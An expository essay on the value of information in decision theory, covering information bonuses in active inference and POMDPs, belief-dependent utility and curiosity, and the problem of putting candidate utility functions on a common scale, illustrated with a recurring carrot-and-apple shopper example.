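Some theories of behaviour include just such a bonus. In active inference, an approach from neuroscience, agents choose acts by a quantity called expected free energy. It combines how well the expected observations match the agent's preferences with how much information they provide. For an agent that can pay c to observe before committing itself, *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) gives the value of observing as

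−c + I(b) + Σ_o P(o | b) · V(b_o),

where I(b) is the information gain. The last term is already the value of choosing after the observation, as in the Bellman equation, so I(b) is an addition to it.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains when such a bonus is useful. An open-loop agent plans as if its future observations would not change its beliefs, so it never takes the 80 per cent test, which costs 0.4 and appears to bring no benefit. Because the test yields 0.278 bits, the agent will take it if the bonus is more than about 1.44 units per bit. Agents in the original version of active inference plan this way, and Wei argues that the information term makes them behave more like ideal planners. Agents in a later version take future observations into account but keep the term, and Wei notes that gathering information may distract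 them unless their other rewards are large enough.

Even for open-loop agents, the bonus is a rough substitute. At 7.2 units per bit, it matches the 80 per cent test's true value of 2, but it values the perfect test at 7.2 instead of 4 and the 60 per cent test at 0.21 instead of 0. Wei's proof shows that the bonus lowers an upper bound on the agent's loss, but does not establish that it lowers the loss itself. The proof also assumes that every observation yields at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information, while even a perfect test gives the shopper only 1 bit.

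Programmers of learning machines use similar bonuses to encourage exploration, sometimes with strange results. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, recall agents that got stuck in front of a "noisy TV" that flips channels at random. Their bonus was for observations that are hard to predict, and the TV supplied an endless stream of these without helping them earn any real reward. Lidayan and colleagues proved that a bonus is guaranteed not to change which policies are best, whatever the problem, exactly when every payment has the form

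γ · φ(h′) − φ(h),

where φ is some function of the agent's history, and h and h′ are its histories before and after the latest step. Over the agent's whole life, these payments add up to the same amount whatever it does. A shopper who received a bonus for becoming surer of their taste would have to give it back at the till. Such a bonus can still help a machine that has not yet learned to plan well, but it gives an ideal planner no further reason to learn.

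Another approach is to use the value of information to decide what to plan for, without adding it to the reward. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) do this in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. At each belief, their planner compares the value of planning for every possible observation with the value of ignoring the next one. If ignoring it would lose no more than a fraction κ of the value, the planner doesn't branch on it, and can use the time saved to look further ahead. They prove that the loss from doing this is at most proportional to κ.

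In Laouar and colleagues' simulations of three tasks, this method earned more reward than all the planners they compared it with. One task was a game of laser tag with about 1.5 million possible observations. A planner that favours acts by the entropy of their observations did worst on all three tasks. Laouar and colleagues suggest that it looks for observations that are informative but irrelevant to the task.

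They prefer a fraction to a fixed threshold on the grounds that it does not depend on the size of the rewards. The fraction stays the same if we multiply every utility by the same positive number, but it changes if we add the same number to every utility. With κ at 5 per cent, a planner would attend to the shopper's 80 per cent test, since ignoring it loses 2 out of 8, or 25 per cent. If we add 100 to every utility, the loss is 2 out of 108, or about 2 per cent, and the planner ignores the test, although the shopper's preferences have not changed.

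### Rewarding beliefs directly

In some problems, the designers do want to reward the belief itself. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, replaced the average reward Σ_s b(s) · r(s, a) in the Bellman equation with any function ρ(b, a) of the belief and the act. They call the result a ρPOMDP. A typical choice is

ρ(b) = log₂ N + Σ_s b(s) · log₂ b(s),

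where N is the number of states. This is 0 when the agent thinks all states are equally likely and reaches its maximum when the agent is certain. They proved that if ρ is convex, the value function is convex too, so standard methods of solution still work with some adaptation.

Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is "always a means, not an end", so a well-defined problem should reward only states and acts. In medical diagnosis, for example, we can reward a correct final diagnosis instead of the doctor's certainty. They reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use. Someone who sends a robot to explore or watch over an area may not know what it will find, so they cannot say in advance what they will do about it.

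They add that an ordinary reward cannot always describe the goal. If the task is to know where a hidden object is, the robot can succeed without seeing it, by ruling out every other place. A reward based only on states and acts cannot distinguish a robot that has worked out where the object is from one that is in the same position but has not.

Adding acts can get around this difficulty. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) describes a framework from Spaan and colleagues, *POMDPs with information rewards*, that lets the agent make a prediction at each step. The prediction has no effect on the world but earns a reward that depends on the true state, for example 1 if the robot names the right location. A robot that knows where the object is will then earn more on average. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction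 Reward* (2020) reports earlier work showing that a ρPOMDP can be converted into an equivalent problem of this kind when ρ is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. A smooth function such as the one above has to be approximated.

De Lara (2026), in *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, proved a more general result. Every piece of information has at least as much value in decision problem A as in decision problem B exactly when A is equivalent to B plus a separate decision, with the utilities of the two added together. This is because, apart from technical conditions, any convex function of belief is the value function of some decision.

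To find the extra decision behind the shopper's bonus, suppose that, besides buying food, the shopper has to state a probability q that they like carrots. They score log₂ q if they like carrots and log₂(1 − q) if they don't. Their best choice is q = p, which has an expected score of p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). A test raises that expected score by exactly its information gain. The 55 per cent test now has a use, because it changes what the shopper should state even when it doesn't change what they should buy.

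The bonus is therefore a mistake for a shopper who only wants a good meal, since they have no second decision to make. It could be right for an explorer whose employer will make decisions later, if the bonus reflects what those decisions are worth. The employer still has to judge which facts will matter and by how much, because a bonus for certainty about everything would reward locating a pebble as much as locating a missing person.

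## Information wanted for its own sake

People often want to know things that will never affect a decision, such as who committed the murder in a novel. They may also refuse to learn things that could affect one. *Can anticipatory feelings explain anomalous choices of information sources?* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) cites a study in which 46 per cent of people who had given blood for a genetic test of susceptibility to breast cancer declined to hear the result.

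The value function V cannot represent either attitude, because it includes the value of knowledge only insofar as knowledge helps the agent choose. Economists have therefore added the agent's beliefs to its utility function.

### A term for belief

In its simplest form, the agent's utility is

u_θ(x) + g(b),

where x is the outcome, b is the belief the agent holds after any observation, and g assigns a number to each belief. The best the agent can do from belief p is then W(p) = V(p) + g(p), and a test is worth Σ_e P(e) · W(p_e) − W(p). This is the ordinary value of information plus the expected change in g. If g is convex, the expected change is never negative, and the agent likes knowing things whether or not it can use them. If g is concave, the change is never positive.

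Unlike V, g can stay the same when the shop sells out of something. It can be as stable as a liking for apples, so a wish to know can be one of the agent's preferences, with its own utility function.

Suppose the shopper enjoys the suspense of not knowing what they like, with g(p) = 20p(1 − p). This is 5 when they have no idea (p = 0.5) and 0 when they are certain. They start with no idea and can buy carrots, apples or the mixed bag.

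| Free test | Change in V | Change in g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 55% of the time | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Right 80% of the time | 2 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Always right | 4 | −5 | −1 |

The shopper accepts the 80 per cent test but refuses the weaker test and the perfect one. The weaker test is useless and slightly spoils the suspense, while the perfect test ends the suspense altogether.

Wanting information for its own sake can also mean wanting it early. Suppose a letter on your desk says whether you have won a prize to be awarded next month, and you can do nothing about it either way. Ordinary expected utility theory makes you indifferent between opening the letter now and waiting, because your overall chance of the prize is the same. David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped the assumption of indifference in 1978. In a simple version of their model, having a chance q of the prize is worth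 h(q) to you today. Opening the letter is worth q · h(1) + (1 − q) · h(0), and leaving it shut is worth h(q). You open it if h is convex and wait if h is concave, so h plays the same role as g.

Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak studied attitudes to information without putting beliefs into the utility function. Their agents care only about physical outcomes but may violate independence, which can make them dislike information, as it did for the agent with the risk-averse rule. The agent in this section satisfies independence but has preferences about more than physical outcomes.

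### What Bayesian updating rules out

Eliaz and Spiegler ask whether a model of this kind can explain how people choose their sources of information. They let beliefs affect utility in more complicated ways than g does, for example by changing how much the agent enjoys an outcome. If the agent picks its best act at each belief, we can still summarise the result in a single function W. They assume that W is continuous and that the agent updates by Bayes' rule.

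Their first result is that choices between tests don't reveal which beliefs the agent would like to hold. Let p be a newspaper reader's probability that the left is right on a political question. One reader has W(p) = p² and is happier the surer they are of the left's view. Another has W(p) = p² − 2p and is happier the surer they are of the right's. The two functions differ only by the term −2p. A Bayesian's later probabilities average out to the present one, so no newspaper can change the expected value of that term, and the two readers place the same value on any given newspaper. A reader with W(p) = p, who likes to believe the left, has no reason to prefer one newspaper to another.

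The constants c_θ cancelled for the same reason when the agent's acts could not change the probabilities of the candidate utility functions. The result undermines the idea that people choose sources likely to confirm what they want to believe, because a Bayesian who chooses such a source will give less weight to its confirmation.

The second result concerns a patient who wants the most accurate test available when almost sure of being healthy, but avoids accurate tests when almost sure of being ill. This seems a natural way for an anxious person to behave, yet no function W produces it. The argument for two states is short:

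1. Let p be the probability of being healthy. By the first result, we can add a straight line to W without changing any choice between tests, so we can set W(0) = W(1) = 0. A perfect test then has an expected W of 0 at every starting belief.
2. Pick any belief x between 0 and 1, say 0.1. From a starting belief of 0.99, some test leaves the patient certain of being healthy about 98.9 per cent of the time and at 0.1 otherwise.
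3. The patient prefers the perfect test to every other test when they start near 1, including this one. So W(0.1) cannot be positive.
4. The same argument applies to every x, so W is never positive. The perfect test is then at least as good as any other test at every starting belief, including those near 0.

The argument also works in reverse, so a patient who ranks the perfect test last when nearly sure of one state must rank it last whatever their beliefs. Eliaz and Spiegler apply the result to a manager who consults advisers only when fairly sure of what they will say. The model cannot explain this behaviour either.

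In their third example, a student chooses a thesis adviser. An objective adviser always tells the truth. A lenient one praises every good thesis and, say, 10 per cent of the bad ones. A tough one condemns every bad thesis and 10 per cent of the good ones. Whenever the student thinks the thesis is more likely good than bad, they prefer the lenient adviser to the objective one and the objective one to the tough one. W is again 0 when the student is certain either way. If the student starts at 0.6, praise from the lenient adviser raises their probability of a good thesis to about 0.94, while criticism makes them certain that it is bad. They prefer the lenient adviser to the objective one, so W(0.94) must be positive. If they start at 0.993, criticism from the tough adviser lowers the probability to about 0.94, while praise makes them certain that the thesis is good. They prefer the objective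 adviser to the tough one, so W(0.94) must be negative.

A more lenient adviser gives praise more often, but each piece of praise is less convincing. Our intuition goes wrong here because we tend to notice only the first effect.

Beliefs may still affect well-being despite these results, and any concave W represents a simple dislike of information. The problem arises when a person's attitude to complete information varies with what they already believe. Eliaz and Spiegler note that it did not arise in earlier models of anxious patients because those models used a single starting belief.

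They see three ways out: give up expected utility over beliefs, let utility depend on the earlier belief as well as the later one, or give up Bayes' rule. They favour the last. In their example, an agent treats every verdict as final, however unreliable its source. A student who did this, starting with a belief of 0.6 that the thesis was good, would have a 0.64 chance of becoming certain of it under the lenient adviser, 0.6 under the objective one and 0.54 under the tough one. If the student simply enjoys believing that the thesis is good, they will rank the advisers in that order. The average of the student's later beliefs now depends on the adviser, so the student's choices can also reveal which beliefs they like.

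Russell Golman and George Loewenstein's theory of information gaps is closer to the second way out. An information gap is a question that someone is aware of but cannot answer. In the theory, utility depends on the person's beliefs about the answers and on how much attention they pay to each question. In a simple version, a question contributes

w · (Σ_i P(i) · v_i − H),

where w is the attention, v_i is how pleasant it is to believe answer i, and H is the entropy of the person's beliefs about the answer, which measures how unsure they are. If w is fixed, this is a convex function of belief and the person is curious. But news can also raise w, especially if it is surprising.

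Suppose a patient thinks there is a 0.1 probability that they are ill, with v = −10 for being ill and 0 for being healthy. At w = 1 and with entropy in bits, not knowing is worth −1 − 0.47 = −1.47. If attention stays the same, finding out is worth −1 on average, so the patient wants to know. If bad news would double their attention to the illness, finding out is worth 0.1 × 2 × (−10) = −2 on average, so they would rather not know.

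Because surprise affects attention, the utility of a belief depends on what the person believed before, so Eliaz and Spiegler's results do not cover this theory. They raise two objections to such models. The first is that the belief a person starts with today is the one they ended with yesterday, which could lead to a regress. The second is that choices between tests cannot show how a person compares the same later belief reached from two different starting points. The second objection would be weaker if psychologists could measure attention separately.

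### Decisions that imitate curiosity

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, show how hard it is to tell whether someone who pays for a test enjoys knowing the answer or has a use for it. They define the cost of uncertainty in a decision problem as the value of a perfect test, which is 10 − V(p) for the shopper with no taste for suspense. They call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem. A measure is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero whenever the agent is certain.

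They present this as a restatement of the result, familiar from the shopper's bonus, that convex functions of belief are the value functions of decisions. Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a geometric proof. At each belief q, draw the straight line (or plane, with more than two hypotheses) that touches the function there and otherwise lies on or below it. The line's height where hypothesis θ is certain becomes the utility of an act when θ is true. This gives one act for each belief, and the best act at q is the one whose line touches the function at q. For g(p) = −p(1 − p), the act for belief q has utility −(1 − q)² if the hypothesis is true and −q² if it is false. These utilities are a penalty for stating the probability q, and the agent minimizes the expected penalty by stating what it believes.

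For two hypotheses, Frankel and Kamenica build every decision problem out of simple bets. Imagine a ticket that costs r units of utility and pays 1 if the shopper likes carrots. The shopper buys it if p is above r, so it is worth max(0, p − r). This function is flat up to r and then rises with a slope of 1. We can therefore build any convex function with a finite number of kinks from a straight line and some tickets, using as many tickets at each price as the amount by which the slope increases there. The shopper's own value function is

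V(p) = 10(1 − p) + 10 · max(0, p − 0.4) + 10 · max(0, p − 0.6).

The straight line doesn't change the value of any test. For valuing information, choosing among carrots, apples and the mixed bag is the same as being offered ten tickets at 0.4 and ten at 0.6. The 80 per cent test, for example, adds 0.1 to the value of each ticket, or 2 in total.

To represent a smooth function, we need tickets at a continuous range of prices, with a density at price r equal to the function's second derivative at r. For −p(1 − p), the density is the same at every price. For negative entropy in natural units, it is 1/(r(1 − r)), which grows so fast near 0 and 1 that the total number of tickets is infinite. Someone who values information by how much it reduces entropy therefore chooses tests like someone who doesn't value information for its own sake but expects to be offered a great many bets at very long or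 very short odds.

Some tastes for information do show in behaviour. *Suspense and surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models an audience that enjoys changes in its beliefs, where a moment is more surprising the further the current belief is from the previous one. Suppose a reader gives each of two possible endings a probability of 0.5 and gets pleasure equal to the distance their belief moves. Learning the ending at once is worth 0.5. A hint that is right 80 per cent of the time is worth 0.3, and learning the ending after the hint is worth another 0.32 on average, for a total of 0.62. The reader will therefore make some effort to get the hint first.

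A decision-maker has no reason to do this, since the ending makes the hint useless. Frankel and Kamenica prove that a measure of how much news is worth corresponds to a decision problem exactly when it is never negative, is zero for news that changes no belief, and gives two pieces of news the same expected total in either order. Distance fails the last condition, because the hint adds to the total only if it comes before the ending. Squared distance meets it, since the ending alone is worth 0.25 and the hint followed by the ending is worth 0.09 + 0.16, also 0.25.

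We can't tell from a choice between single tests at p = 0.5 whether a reader values distance from 0.5 for its own sake. That distance is a convex function of p, and a reader offered two tickets priced at 0.5, one on each outcome, would make the same choice. To tell the two readers apart, we need to see how they choose between sequences of news.

### Starters and desserts

By De Lara's theorem, one agent values all information at least as much as another exactly when the first in effect faces the second's decision plus a separate one. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility*, an earlier paper by De Lara (2025), illustrates this with three diners at an unfamiliar restaurant. All three get a main course. One also chooses a starter, another chooses either a starter or a dessert, and the third chooses both.

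Let p be the probability that the chef trained in France rather than China. The starters are onion soup, worth 4 if the chef trained in France and 0 otherwise, and dumplings, worth 4 if the chef trained in China and 0 otherwise. The desserts are fruit, worth 3 either way, and a soufflé, worth 4 if the chef trained in France and 0 otherwise. The table shows what two pieces of information are worth to each diner.

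| The diner chooses | Full information, starting at p = 0.5 | A review that moves p from 0.75 to 0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A starter | 2 | 0 |
| A starter or a dessert | 1 | 0.5 |
| A starter and a dessert | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The diner who can have a dessert instead of a starter values full information less than the diner who gets only a starter, because fruit is a safe alternative. But the diner with this choice values the review more than the starter-only diner does, because bad news about the French dishes would lead them to order fruit. The diner who gets both courses values each piece of information at least as much as the starter-only diner, and by De Lara's theorem the same is true of any other information.

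De Lara calls combining two lists of options a union and adding a separate choice a fusion. A union's value function is the higher of the two original value functions at each belief, while a fusion's is their sum. In a fusion, the value of any test is therefore also a sum, and since neither part can be negative, the extra choice never makes information less valuable. For the converse, De Lara starts from Whitmeyer's condition that the difference between the new and original value functions is convex, which makes this difference the value function of the extra choice. A union makes all information at least as valuable only when a fusion could have produced the same value function.

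The comparison depends on the unit of utility. Doubling all of one diner's utilities leaves their preferences unchanged, but on De Lara's account the diner then counts as facing the same choice twice. Saying that one person values information more than another therefore assumes that their utilities are already on a common scale.

### What an extra decision cannot imitate

If g is convex, V + g is the value function of a fusion. A shopper who is curious about their own tastes will choose the same tests at the same prices as a shopper who isn't curious but has a second, hidden decision to make. To tell them apart, we would have to know every decision the shopper expects to face. An experimenter can take away the uses they know of for a piece of information, but the person may have others, such as a conversation next week in which the answer would help.

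Adding decisions, however, can never make an agent refuse a free test, because a sum of convex value functions is convex. So no hidden decision can explain why the suspense-loving shopper refuses one. But people who turn down free information do not necessarily dislike knowing. They may not trust their own reactions, or they may worry about what other people will do. Eliaz and Spiegler add that someone with little self-control may avoid information today to discipline their future self.

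An aversion can also stay hidden behind a use. Suppose the greengrocer fills bags in any proportion, as in Ramsey's case, so that V(p) = 10(1 − p(1 − p)). Let the shopper have a milder taste for suspense, g(p) = 5p(1 − p). Then

W(p) = 10 − 5p(1 − p) = 5 + 5(1 − p(1 − p)).

This value function is convex, so the shopper accepts every free test. Apart from the constant, it is also the value function of a shopper who has no taste for suspense and cares half as much about food. The two would pay the same for every test, and we could tell them apart only by learning how much each cares about food.

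In the shop with three options, even a slight taste for suspense would show in behavior, because a shopper with any strictly concave g will refuse a test too weak to change the purchase.

### Information and attitudes to risk

Belavkin (2014), in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, argues that rational agents will avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses if they also value the information that random events communicate. People tend to prefer $100 for certain to a one-third chance of $300, but prefer a one-third chance of losing $300 to a certain loss of $100. If utility is linear in money, expected utility theory predicts that they will be indifferent in both cases, and a utility function that makes people always risk-averse or always risk-seeking can explain only one of the preferences. A lottery with an uncertain result has entropy, so it has the potential to convey information.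 Valuing that potential would add a term to expected utility that is not linear in the probabilities of the prizes.

The argument uses two curves, which show the highest and lowest expected utility an agent could get with at most a given amount of information. For the shopper without a taste for suspense, the highest value rises from 6 with no information to 10 with one bit, while the lowest falls from 5 to 0. The upper curve is concave and the lower one is convex for any measure of information. Belavkin applies the upper curve to gains and the lower one to losses, and joins them into an S-shape like the one psychologists use to describe attitudes to gains and losses.

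The shapes of the curves are correct, and they don't conflict with the convexity of V, because V is a function of belief, not of the amount of information. However, they don't explain the choices. The $300 gamble has the same probabilities, and therefore the same entropy, whether the money is a gain or a loss. If the agent adds a value for entropy to the expected money, it must add the same amount to the gamble in both cases, so it will prefer the gamble both times or the certain sum both times. The reversal comes from using a different curve for losses, which is an additional assumption that doesn't follow from valuing information.

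The lower curve is also an odd measure of the value of information, because it describes a shopper who uses a taste test to buy the food they like least. The player can't use the result of the $300 gamble, since they have nothing left to decide once they learn it.

A taste for information makes utility non-linear in belief, since g is curved. But the agent still ranks lotteries over beliefs by expected utility, so it satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions if we count beliefs as part of the outcome. It can then prefer to learn a result early, or never to learn it, without violating independence.

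## Putting candidate utility functions on one scale

The shopper's table assigns 10 to carrots for a carrot lover and 10 to apples for an apple lover. Most of our conclusions about the shopper depend on those two tens representing equal amounts of utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't guarantee. The mixture utility adds numbers from different columns, so it is undefined until somebody chooses a unit for each column.

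### Humans, chickens and elephants

In Chris Leong's thread, Scott Garrabrant showed how much this choice can matter. In his example, an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses, one in which a human life and a chicken's life have the same value and one in which the human's is worth a million times more.

| | Equal value | Human worth a million times more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human fixed at 1: human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
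| Human fixed at 1: chicken | 1 | 0.000001 | about 0.5 |
| Chicken fixed at 1: human | 1 | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 |
| Chicken fixed at 1: chicken | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Humans are worth about twice as much as chickens on average if we fix the human's value at 1, and about 500,000 times as much if we fix the chicken's value at 1. Both calculations use the same probabilities and the same preferences under each hypothesis. An agent certain of either hypothesis would not have to choose between the two scales.

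A reader of the thread recognised the problem from an essay by Brian Tomasik on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and a human are about to suffer temporary pain, and we can spare either the human or both elephants. Tomasik assumes for illustration that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. We give equal probability to every animal counting the same and to animals counting in proportion to their neurons. If helping the human is worth 1, helping the elephants is worth either 2 or ½, which averages 1.25. If helping the elephants is worth 1, helping the human is worth either ½ or 2, which also averages 1.25. As with the uncertain weights for the carrot and apple columns earlier, whichever option we use as the unit looks worse.

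This resembles the two-envelopes paradox. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. Call the amount in it x. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain 2x or x/2, for an average of 1.25x, so you should swap. But by the same argument, you should then swap back. Ackermans (2025) traces versions of this argument to three kinds of mistake, one of which is overlooking that the unit of measurement may vary. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, x is £10 when the other envelope has more and £20 when it has less. Measured in pounds, you are equally likely to gain or lose £10 by swapping, so the paradox disappears.

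Some doubts about elephants can be resolved the same way. Suppose we care only about pleasure, and measure it by the firing of neurons in certain parts of the brain. We know that a happy human scores 1, and we think two happy elephants are equally likely to score ½ or 2. The elephants then have the higher expected score, 1.25, and we have no reason to switch back to the human, since we would be equally likely to gain ½ or lose 1. This is doubt about a fact, and a single utility function covers both possibilities. In the moral version there are two utility functions, and Tomasik points out that we could multiply the one that favours humans by 1,000 without changing any preference it represents. Sparing the human would then be worth 500.5 on average, and sparing the elephants 251.

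If the shopper cares only about enjoyment and doesn't know how much each food will give them, both columns are in the same unit, but the columns have no common unit if they represent two views about what is worth wanting.

The choice of scale can change the decision even when the candidates rank the outcomes the same way. Tomasik quotes an example by Alex Mennen in which an agent is sure it prefers C to B and B to A. The agent thinks C is equally likely to be 2 or 10 times as far above A as B is. It must choose between B and a lottery that gives C with 20 per cent probability and A otherwise. If A is set at 0 and B at 1, the lottery is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the agent should take the lottery. If A is set at 0 and C at 1, the lottery is worth 0.2 and B is worth (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, so the agent should take B.

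### Rescaling the shopper's table

The value of information has the same problem. If we triple every number in the apple column, an apple lover's preferences stay the same, but the uncertain shopper's change. The third column below shows the effect with each hypothesis still at probability ½. In the last column, we also change the probabilities.

| | Original table | Apple column tripled | Tripled, with probabilities ¾ for carrots and ¼ for apples |
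|---|---|---|---|
| Carrots | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Apples | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Mixed bag | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Taste, then buy what you like | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Value of a perfect test | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Value of the 80 per cent test | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |

After the tripling, the shopper should buy apples instead of the mixed bag. A perfect test adds 5 to the 15 that apples are worth without it, but this 5 can't be compared directly with the original 4 because the unit has changed. Suppose instead that tasting spoils the shopper's appetite and takes 3 points off their meal, whichever food they like. In the original table, tasting is then worth 10 − 3 = 7, more than the mixed bag. Tripling the apple column also triples the loss in that column, so tasting is now worth (7 + 21)/2 = 14. That is less than 15, so the shopper should buy apples without tasting. The largest loss they should accept falls from 4 points to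 2.5.

The scale also affects which test is better. The rare sign appears to one carrot lover in 25 and to no apple lovers. A second sign might appear to one apple lover in 25 and to no carrot lovers. In the original table, each sign is worth 0.08. After the tripling, the first is worth 0.2, and the second is worth nothing because the shopper was going to buy apples anyway. If we had tripled the carrot column instead, only the second sign would be useful.

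### Probability times scale

In the last column of the table, every number is 1.5 times its original value. The shopper's preferences are therefore the same as at the start, and this includes their preferences about which tests to take and what to give up for them. We saw earlier that purchases and choices between menus depend only on the product of a hypothesis's probability and its utilities. The same is true of choices to learn. Let d be a policy that assigns a purchase d(e) to every test result e. Its expected utility is

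Σ_θ P(θ) · Σ_e P(e | θ) · u_θ(d(e)).

Suppose we multiply each u_θ by a positive number k_θ and replace each P(θ) with P(θ)/(k_θ · Z), where Z = Σ_θ P(θ)/k_θ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factors k_θ cancel, so the expected utility of every policy is multiplied by 1/Z, whatever the reliability of the test, P(e | θ). For the shopper, Z is ½ + ⅙ = ⅔, so 1/Z is 1.5. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so watching the shopper sample and wait would not help us tell their probabilities from the scale of their utilities.

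Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the general point in a 1990 article on state-dependent utilities. Unless we assume, as Savage did, that an outcome has the same utility in every state, we can explain the agent's preferences equally well with any other probability function that gives positive probability to the same states, if we adjust the utilities to compensate.

They illustrate this with currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an investor is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 in the first case and one that pays $1 in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the investor thinks they are equally likely. But the first ticket pays 100 yen and the second pays 150, so if a yen has the same utility in both cases, the investor must give the first case a probability of 0.6. The investor's bets are consistent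 with either combination of probabilities and utilities.

We could measure the shopper's probabilities by offering them bets on their own taste only if we knew that the prize is worth as much to a carrot lover as to an apple lover, which is the kind of comparison we were missing. In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, a 2016 note, the agent has to supply the comparisons between states itself, through preferences over lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome. The agent also has preferences over ordinary acts. If both sets of preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and agree within each state, they can be represented by state-dependent utilities and probabilities, with limited room for choice in the probabilities.

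### A common good

One remedy is to measure everything against a good that has the same value under every hypothesis, as Dekel and colleagues suggested for menus. Houlding did this implicitly by making an apple worth 1 to the diner however good bananas turned out to be. A commenter on Garrabrant's example proposed money, arguing that we should be able to say how much we would pay to save a human life under each hypothesis, and that this would convert one scale into the other. Garrabrant replied that this merely normalises on the dollar, and that we could equally ask how many chickens we would kill to save a human. The commenter answered that the real unit was their own effort, and ultimately their pleasure and pain, which they experience directly, unlike the number of dead chickens in the world.

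This reply is fair when the hypotheses are about the shopper's taste in food, because the shopper will probably spend a spare pound on much the same things whatever they like to eat. It is less convincing when the hypotheses are about what matters. If chickens count as much as humans, a pound may do far more good than it otherwise would, because protecting a chicken costs little. Giving the pound the same value under both hypotheses then favours one of them.

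Commenters on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, discussed the same idea for moral theories. One liked that the result would not depend on far-fetched possibilities, but saw that it could go badly wrong for a theory on which money hardly matters, because we would have to inflate all its other values to bring the dollar up to the standard. The commenter suggested using a broad basket of resources instead, such as a small share of everything one owns. Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar reflects only the agent's present circumstances. The commenter later found another problem. Suppose that on some theory, the value of money spent on its goals grows with the logarithm of the amount. The less we spend, the more an extra dollar is worth on that theory, so the more we must shrink its scale to keep the dollar's value constant. This gives us reason to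 spend even less, until we spend nothing on those goals.

Moral theories may also share several goods, and the scale depends on which one we use to set it. Average utilitarians want to raise the average level of well-being, and total utilitarians want to raise the sum. If we assume that the two theories agree about worlds that contain one person, almost everything in a world of billions matters far more on the total view, and an agent would nearly always follow that view even if they thought the average view much more likely. If we assume instead that the theories agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the agent would almost always follow the average view. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use this example to argue that we need a more neutral way to set the scale.

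### Asking about pairs

Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, looked for conditions under which it makes sense to average the candidates' expected utilities. According to Houlding, Boutilier assumes that all the candidates have the same best and worst outcomes, and that each of these outcomes has the same utility in every candidate. We can then treat the agent's situation as a two-stage gamble, first over utility functions and then over outcomes, and the average has its usual justification.

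The shopper doesn't meet this condition, because carrots are best in one column and worst in the other. Mennen's example does meet it. A is always worst and C always best, so we set A at 0 and C at 1, and the agent should take B. But the agent may be sure that C is best and still wonder how much better it is than A. By using the same two numbers under both hypotheses, we assume that the difference is the same under both.

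Houlding's own method does without a shared best and worst outcome. The agent first considers pairs of an outcome and a hypothesis, as in the construction of U*, and picks the best and worst pairs of all. These get 1 and 0. For each hypothesis θ, the agent then answers two questions. What chance of the best pair, with the worst pair otherwise, would be exactly as good as the best outcome under θ? And what chance would be exactly as good as the worst outcome under θ? If we call the answers h_θ and l_θ, the utility of any pair is

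U*(x, θ) = l_θ + (h_θ − l_θ) · v_θ(x),

where v_θ is the candidate utility function rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The shopper might think that apples for an apple lover are best of all, that eating the wrong food is equally bad for everyone, and that carrots for a carrot lover are as good as a one-third chance of the best pair. The best carrot pair then gets ⅓ and the best apple pair gets 1, which is the tripled table on a smaller scale. If the shopper had answered 1 instead of ⅓, they would have got the original table. The answers settle the zeros as well, which an agent needs if it can change its own tastes.

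Houlding accepts that the agent has to compare gambles that nobody can offer it, and observes that the comparisons get harder as the number of hypotheses grows and may be impossible if there are infinitely many. An agent that could place every pair directly would also already know all its preferences, and the theory was meant for agents that don't. The two questions reduce the work, since the agent can fill in the rest of each column from the candidate utility functions. Houlding also suggests describing the hypotheses in familiar terms, such as "bananas are just as nice as my favourite food", which makes the comparison easier because the favourite food serves as the common good.

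### Making a statistic equal

If the agent can't answer questions about pairs, we might set the units mechanically. Each candidate utility function assigns a number to each option, and we could rescale the functions so that they share some statistic, such as the range (the distance between the highest and lowest number). MacAskill and colleagues compare six rules of this kind. The most familiar is range normalisation, also called the zero-one rule. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories, and economists have used it to compare people. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) describes axioms by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens that lead to this rule. The axioms address how much weight to give each person's utility function in a social decision.

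For the original shopper, all six rules give the same result. Swapping the words "carrots" and "apples" turns one column into the other, so the columns have the same statistics. Armstrong calls exact symmetry the one clear and easy case for comparing utilities. The symmetry here justifies the two tens for anyone who wants to treat the hypotheses alike and has no other information.

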